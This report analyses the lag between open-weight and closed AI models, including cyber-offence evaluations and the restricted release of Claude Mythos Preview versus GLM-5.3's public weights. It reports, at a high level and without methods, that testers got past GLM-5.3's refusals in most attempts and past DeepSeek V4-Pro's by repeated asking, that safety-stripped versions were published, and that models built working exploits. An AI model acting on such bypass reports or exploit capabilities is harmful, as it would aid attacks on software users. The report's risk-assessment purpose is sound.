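| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, almost eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024.

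The four results are not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The LM Arena result may be the most informative, because developers can tune a small model for exam questions more easily than for whatever users ask. Small models were further behind on LM Arena but were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80.

Most people would wait longer than these figures indicate, because the RTX 5090 has far more memory than a typical gaming card and has more than doubled in price since the study. By the same arithmetic, a 16 GB card can hold only about 12 billion parameters. Long answers leave even less room for the model. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would require about 15 GB of cache and reduce the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

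Compression may also add to the lag, because the size limits assume 4-bit weights, while the published scores probably come mostly from models at higher precision. The study left out models that fit only with heavier compression or with some weights kept outside the card's memory. Epoch AI thinks including them would shorten the lag modestly, though they would be somewhat slower or lower in quality.

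Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated the study. In late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, its dated list of work on the subject, still had the August 2025 version and no later one.

Epoch AI's May 2026 data allow a rough check on whether the home lag has shrunk since 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, the Alibaba-hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores 144.9. Alibaba released the model, which is small enough to run on an RTX 5090, in February 2026. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 in February 2025 and OpenAI's o3 147.3 that April, so the leaders passed the Qwen model's level roughly 10 to 12 months before its release. This single comparison has a wide margin of error, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable one, but the result gives no sign that the lag has fallen much below the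 range Epoch AI found in 2025.

### The best open-weight models of any size

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models is shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

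Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when no closed model was significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

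That is a lenient rule. When the team required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It had not caught up with a five-month-old model under the strict rule, though a difference of two points may not count under the lenient one.

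*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using a different index and comparing each open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

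Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grew by another 29 days while no better open-weight model appeared. A lag measured on release day therefore looks shorter than one averaged over the following months, which is how Epoch AI measures it. Raschka counts release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which show no steady trend since 2024.

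None of these models fits on a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). That is 70 times the limit Epoch AI calculated for the RTX 5090. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1,400 GB, eleven times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro. Raschka's three-month figure applies to what companies and governments can run on their own servers, or what individuals can rent, and does not indicate when the same ability will run on a laptop.

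### Security skills

A lag matters most for abilities that people can use to do harm. If open-weight models will soon be able to break into computer systems, the lag is the time that defenders have to find and fix weaknesses with the help of the best closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure it in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

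AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second was a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In the one AISI describes, "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company's network would be.

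In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

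The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But low prices help only with tasks the model can do, and V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for security work when it came out.

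The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's security skills as equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 is far too big for home hardware, and CAISI ran it on data-centre processors, so these figures also measure the lag to open-weight release rather than to home hardware.

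Later results are less favourable to the open-weight models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven.

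In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

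AISI had warned that its July figure of 4–7 months, down from 6–10, might not last. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April, had brought some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had seen.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit one gaming card | 6–12 months |
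| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, security | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability and security | 6 and 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

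Only the first row gives the lag for home hardware. The other rows all give the lag for open-weight models of any size, yet they range from three to seven months.

Some of the spread comes from developers preparing their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests that anyone can look up and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern, though not a perfect one:

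| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking known flaws in Chrome) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not published. It was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public, so tuning to public benchmarks can't fully explain the gap. Test difficulty probably matters too. All three models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so that test can't show which is ahead.

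Long tasks tend to produce larger gaps than short ones, as AISI found with GLM-5.2. A model may complete every early step and still get stuck on a later one. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by making partial progress on many flaws. It did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the leading models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 is therefore somewhat behind if partial progress counts, but it could not do what matters most to an attacker.

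The choice of index and comparison model can also change the measured lag for a single release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. On another index from the same testing firm, it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 among the leading closed models and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

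All the estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind what the leading companies have built, because they count from public release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not offer it to customers until April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add four months to the lag of any model that matches it. Both Epoch AI and Raschka point out that companies may also have stronger unreleased models. The release date is a suitable starting point for comparing available products, but a company deciding how long to withhold a model needs to count from the day the model exists.

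The evidence suggests that open-weight models lag the frontier by about three to six months on popular tests and perhaps six to ten months on unfamiliar or long tasks. A capability probably takes closer to a year than six months to reach home hardware, and longer for anyone without an expensive graphics card.

### Cheaper results and everyday questions

A person who can't run a model at home can pay someone else to run it, so prices also affect access. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Competition and cheaper hardware account for some of the decline, but the researchers attributed about a threefold yearly reduction to better methods alone.

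For many purposes, the lag no longer matters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found in "Intelligence per Watt" that local models already equal or beat the leading ones on most single questions. Once a model on a laptop can write a polite email or explain a tax form, a better closed model adds little for those tasks. The lag remains for work that even the leading models have only recently learned to do.

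### Whether efficiency helps followers or leaders

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that falling training costs have two effects at once. Suppose better chips and methods cut the cost of training a model to a certain level of ability from $100 million to $25 million. Many more organisations can then afford that level, which the paper calls the access effect. But a company that still spends $100 million gets four times as much for its money and can train a better model than before, which the paper calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders should therefore keep discovering new abilities first, even as older ones spread.

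The data clearly show the access effect. Freely available models took 33 months to match GPT-3 and about 14 to match GPT-4, while recent lags are mostly under seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0.

There is also good evidence that the best closed models kept improving. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three days after Willison ran LLaMA-13B, so home users reached GPT-3's level just as the best closed model moved well past it. Between 2023 and late 2025 the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 7 points on Epoch AI's index, and in early 2026 they trailed by 8. Given the uncertainty, the gap hardly changed, although both groups improved greatly. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows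 open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

LM Arena fits the argument less well, since models that run on gaming cards were improving faster there than the leading models. One possible reason is that users' questions don't get harder every year, so the leading models have less room to extend their lead. The performance effect should be strongest on tasks with no obvious ceiling, and the long security tests are closer to that kind of task.

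These comparisons can't separate efficiency from the other things that help followers. Open-weight developers also gain from distillation, and a lag ends only when some company chooses to publish its weights. The argument is also about who has the most computing power, not who keeps their weights private. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more computation to train Llama 3.1 405B than Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closed model that Llama matched in 2024. If one of the biggest spenders publishes its best model, the open-weight lag can disappear immediately. The lag for home hardware would last longer, because a model with 405 billion parameters takes up more than 200 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

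## A restricted release in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

A developer can try to make sure that defenders use whatever time the lag in security skills gives them to fix their software. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by giving a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that would use it for defence. Twenty weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model almost as good at attacking software, for anyone to download.

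### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, attributed its security skills to its general ability at programming and reasoning. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an outsider crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

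In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic write that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks, more than its ability to find them. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and writing a good one had been a rare skill.

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon, and thought some of them might be less careful. A general release would have given attackers and defenders access on the same day, so Anthropic gave defenders access first. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model before widely offering models as capable as Mythos Preview.

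### Who got access

The model went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days after the restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | 0 |
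| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more | 56 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected partners access | 129 |
| 25 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 140 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals | 182 |

The June group came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each member had to meet security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

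Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor, Mythos 5, a week later. The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. By October Anthropic was widening access again. Its new tiers let qualifying security professionals use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer automatic blocks on security work.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

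Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.3 followed 59 days later with the same underlying model, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training. In the card, Z.ai also wrote that the model's security skills had developed faster than the company expected. The gains can't have been a complete surprise, though, because Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

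The model card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits, with partial credit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed out of 869, six-hour budget) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The three newer models are effectively tied on CyberGym, since the gaps are under a point and Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks only once. GLM-5.3 was far better than its predecessor at building exploits but well behind the best American models of August.

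Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying weights. In the meantime Z.ai offered the model to selected partners, much as Anthropic had done. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security firms.

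Z.ai described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

GLM-5.3's developer published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The security partners therefore had exclusive access to the model for 11 days. That is enough time to test it, but little time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

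### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

On 29 September Anthropic published its own comparison of the two models, written by Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the detailed results.

On ExploitBench, the test built on known Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. The benchmark has only 41 flaws, which suggests ten attempts at each, so the results depend heavily on a small set of problems.

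For the other test, Anthropic drew 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software automatically. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, which is consistent with CAISI's earlier outside assessment that the two were equal in security. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had too few successes to rank one above the other on so small a difference.

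Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to an expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. One trial can't establish a success rate, but it shows more about real use than a benchmark of old flaws.

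The two models differed much more in their safeguards. Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method, and none of the methods worked on Claude models with safeguards. Part of this difference comes from Claude being closed, since one of the methods requires the weights. The tests were simulations in which no code ran, so they measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would have succeeded. According to Anthropic, several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed within days of its release.

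Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments come to distrust open-weight models from China. It also had its earlier decision to defend. On the other hand, a near tie is not flattering to a company that had presented Mythos Preview as exceptional, and others have reached similar conclusions. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in security so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, which from late August leads back to late April, shortly after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

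GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the model Anthropic withheld in April, but not with the models Anthropic and OpenAI had by August.

### What defenders did in twenty weeks

By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Many were also using Mythos Preview to write fixes and check new software before release.

Fixing the flaws turned out to be slower than finding them, because someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, tell the maintainers privately, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck, and said it would gradually move its support towards those steps. For flaws still open in April, it had published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, which would let it prove later what it had known without revealing those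 details early.

Anthropic's announcements don't show how much of the backlog the partners cleared. In April, Anthropic reported that maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws and a set of flaws in Linux, and promised to report within 90 days on what else partners had fixed. In June, it gave the number of flaws found, but not the number fixed or an estimate of how many machines were still running vulnerable versions.

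Both numbers matter more than the 10,000 because announcing a fix also tells attackers that there was a flaw, which makes every machine without the fix an easier target. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for one publicly known flaw at a cost of $20.40.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws could only have been found with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, concludes that Mythos Preview's improvement at writing exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend. The improvement at finding flaws was harder to establish, because spending on the search had surged too. If 50 large organisations look much harder for flaws, they will find more with almost any good model.

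Z.ai's models found flaws for defenders as well. When the company announced GLM-5.3, it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It also offered to scan code for open-source maintainers who asked.

### What it costs to run GLM-5.3

Publishing the weights did not put GLM-5.3 on laptops. The model has 753 billion parameters, so at 4.5 bits each:

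753 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 424 GB

That is more than three times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro and 13 times that of Nvidia's top gaming card. Even at 2 bits per weight, the model would take up 188 GB. Running it with most of the weights offloaded to storage would be very slow for security work, which uses a great many tokens. At GLM-5.3's usual speed of 115 tokens per second, Z.ai's six-hour budget on ExploitGym allowed up to 2.5 million tokens. Generating that many at one token per second would take 29 days.

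Renting is easier. Six data-centre processors with 80 GB each could hold the compressed weights with 56 GB to spare, and a standard server has eight. Blanco reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 processor-hours for one part of its study, at a cost of around $4,400, which implies $2 an hour. Karpathy's figure for training nanochat was $3. Eight processors would then cost:

| Rate per processor | One hour | One day | 30 days |
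|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $16 | $384 | $11,520 |
| $3 | $24 | $576 | $17,280 |

The hardware therefore costs about $400 to $600 a day. That would deter most people who are merely curious, and perhaps some teenagers with bad intentions, but it would hardly deter a criminal group that expects a ransom, let alone a government.

Setting up such a server takes some skill, but other people have already done part of the work. The model's download page lists 37 compressed versions, and outside companies offer to run it for a fee. The page also records 410,074 downloads in a month, though automated systems and repeat downloads probably account for many of those.

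### Useful time or a delay for honest users

When Anthropic announced the restriction, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) accepted the argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. There is a good case that it got some, since the first partners had the model for 140 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and many had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. The partners were also well chosen, because a fix to Linux or a major browser protects everyone who installs it, so 200 organisations could help far more people than they employ.

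Critics can reply that attackers had other tools throughout. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. But GPT-5.5 was well behind at writing exploits, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic worried about that ability most. Attackers using GPT-5.5 also had to go through OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for abuse.

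The harm to honest users is clearer. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but it had given access to about 200. Small hospitals and volunteer maintainers outside the programme got no head start. Safeguards on public models also hindered defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work. Once GLM-5.3 was public, those rules no longer kept its level of skill from attackers, but they still slowed defenders who wanted a stronger model.

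Lambert, who writes the Interconnects AI newsletter, went further in early October, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, with little visible effect. A wave of critical flaw disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert still largely held to the argument but was nervous about it. The absence of a disaster in September doesn't settle the question, because defenders had been fixing flaws for twenty weeks by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. They would have had no such preparation in April.

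The restriction probably allowed useful time for repairs. It mostly helped people who used popular software whose makers were in the programme and who installed updates promptly. How much it helped depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed on users' machines by 25 August. If most had not been, the main effect was that large companies got a long list of needed repairs before anyone else could compile one.

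OpenAI's earlier restrictions achieved less with the time they gained. The six months before the students published their copy of GPT-2 were slightly longer than the interval here, but nobody could permanently protect readers from convincing fake news, whereas developers can permanently fix a software flaw. Mythos Preview's restriction was much tighter than GPT-3's, but a rival undercut it in a fraction of the 33 months it took with GPT-3. The public is better protected now than it was with GPT-2 in one respect, because GLM-5.3 needs a server and GPT-2 did not.

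In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The 150 organisations that had just joined got a head start of 12 weeks before Z.ai published the weights of such a model. The forecast may still prove right about most companies, but one public set of weights was enough to end the head start for everyone.

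## How much harm public weights add

The warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly about text: misleading news, spam, phishing and faked social media posts. People have been able to produce such text on their own laptops since March 2023, so there has been time to see whether the warnings were right. But misuse on a private computer leaves little trace, so the evidence tends to undercount it.

### What researchers expected from GPT-3

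In 2021, while OpenAI still decided who could use GPT-3, it gave free access to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hundreds of people had worked on Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election, and the CSET researchers wanted to know how much of that work a model could do. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reports how GPT-3 did on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, sometimes with a person editing or selecting its output.

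| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story based on a headline | Good, and more consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to support a different conclusion | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon | Convincing style, unknown effect on readers |
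| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages about Afghanistan and sanctions on China | Some survey respondents changed their positions |

The persuasion result attracted attention because the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. But researchers showed respondents the messages, while a propagandist has to reach strangers first. A survey answer also may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

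A later experiment with US respondents compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The researchers took six English-language articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3 write about the same topics. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, even when nobody improved the prompts or picked the best results.

GPT-3 could evidently write propaganda. CSET called its results a low estimate, since a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples, but it described a flood of automated propaganda as plausible, not inevitable. It also thought China and Russia could almost certainly train and run a similar model themselves. If so, keeping GPT-3's weights private mainly restricted people with less money than a government. CSET advised targeting the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to work out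 who or what wrote it.

### What OpenAI caught, and what it could not see

For about two and a half years, OpenAI has been reporting on covert campaigns that used its models. On 8 October 2026 it described two more, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Much of its published material seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. But they mainly used it to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian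 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under false names.

Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August, promoted a supposed expert community in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the campaign apparently reached only small audiences. OpenAI gave the more serious October campaign its first Category 5 rating for a campaign it had disrupted, and the operators claimed that news outlets had repeated their false stories.

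All of these groups used a closed service, but that reveals almost nothing about how many others used local models. Suppose 100 groups use ChatGPT for propaganda and another 100 use models on their own computers. If OpenAI catches 30 of the first hundred, its reports will describe 30 campaigns, all using ChatGPT. The reports would look the same whether no groups or 1,000 groups were using local models.

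Some propagandists still choose closed services when they could download a capable model for free. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so these operators hid their location with VPNs, and they sent confidential reports through an American company's servers. Perhaps local models were not good enough or convenient enough for them, or perhaps they were careless.

Email providers and social networks can better measure the total, because they see messages wherever the sender wrote them. But they can count scam emails and fake accounts more easily than they can tell which ones involved a local model.

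### Judging the added risk

A spammer who used a local model might have managed without it, so even a confirmed case would not show that the model made things worse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating this added, or marginal, risk. Here are the steps applied to phishing with one of the first LLaMA models on a laptop.

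1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this example, a small criminal group wants to send employees personalised emails that trick them into revealing their passwords.
2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before LLaMA, and one standard message can go to thousands of people. A model adds little to that method. It could help more with personalised messages, which take time to write.
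3. List the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. At 16 tokens per second, the laptop writes a 200-token email in 12.5 seconds, or about 6,900 a day. A person who needs five minutes for each would write 96 in eight hours. This is a large increase in output, but it isn't evidence that more people lose their passwords. The comparison with an API matters too, since a closed developer would catch bulk requests more easily than a single phishing email.
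5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Filters can examine links, senders and account behaviour as well as wording, and employers can require more than a password to log in.
6. State the assumptions. This example assumes that writing time was the group's main constraint, when it might have been finding addresses, getting past filters or using the stolen passwords. It also assumes that filters don't rely heavily on spotting many copies of the same text, which a model can avoid by varying each message.

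On these assumptions, a GPT-3-class model adds little to bulk phishing. It probably adds more to personalised phishing, particularly phishing aimed at people criminals would not previously have thought worth the effort. Nobody can quantify either effect without better evidence for the fourth step.

That step is often missing from published research. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including one on phishing that gave no evidence of marginal risk. They stress that the incomplete studies are insufficient to show that open models increase the danger, though this doesn't make them wrong. Several team members worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but their framework can also lead to conclusions against open models.

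People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older methods. Open image models made the problem worse because users could train them to depict a specific person, and then anyone could use the result without knowing how to edit pictures. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, where users can easily remove the developer's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of harm and thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading. They recommended acting against the specially trained versions and the websites and apps that distribute the images.

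Models on consumer hardware have already done serious harm, though mostly not the kind people predicted for GPT-2. This harm is also easier to observe than phishing, because an image shows who the victim is and the victim can complain. A stolen password doesn't show whether a model wrote the phishing email.

The framework has acknowledged limits. It covers only risks that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh them against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it.

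### The case for caution

According to Kapoor and colleagues, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that open models could be misused for disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. All three existed before open models, so listing them is not enough to make the case for caution.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer can't regain control of them. The safeguards that come with the weights are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's security tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering a program, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

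Irreversibility matters because published weights can become more useful to an attacker over time. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Attackers can take as long as they like, and they benefit from every later improvement in the software around the model. Irreversibility does not make a harmless model dangerous, however, and hardly anyone worries about GPT-2, even though its weights will also be public forever.

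People who download a model's weights can also train it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and the new version scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Z.ai has more money and expertise than most people who download its models, but others with enough computing power could try something similar. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to estimate what other people will be able to do with them years later, as well as what the model can do now.

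### The case for openness

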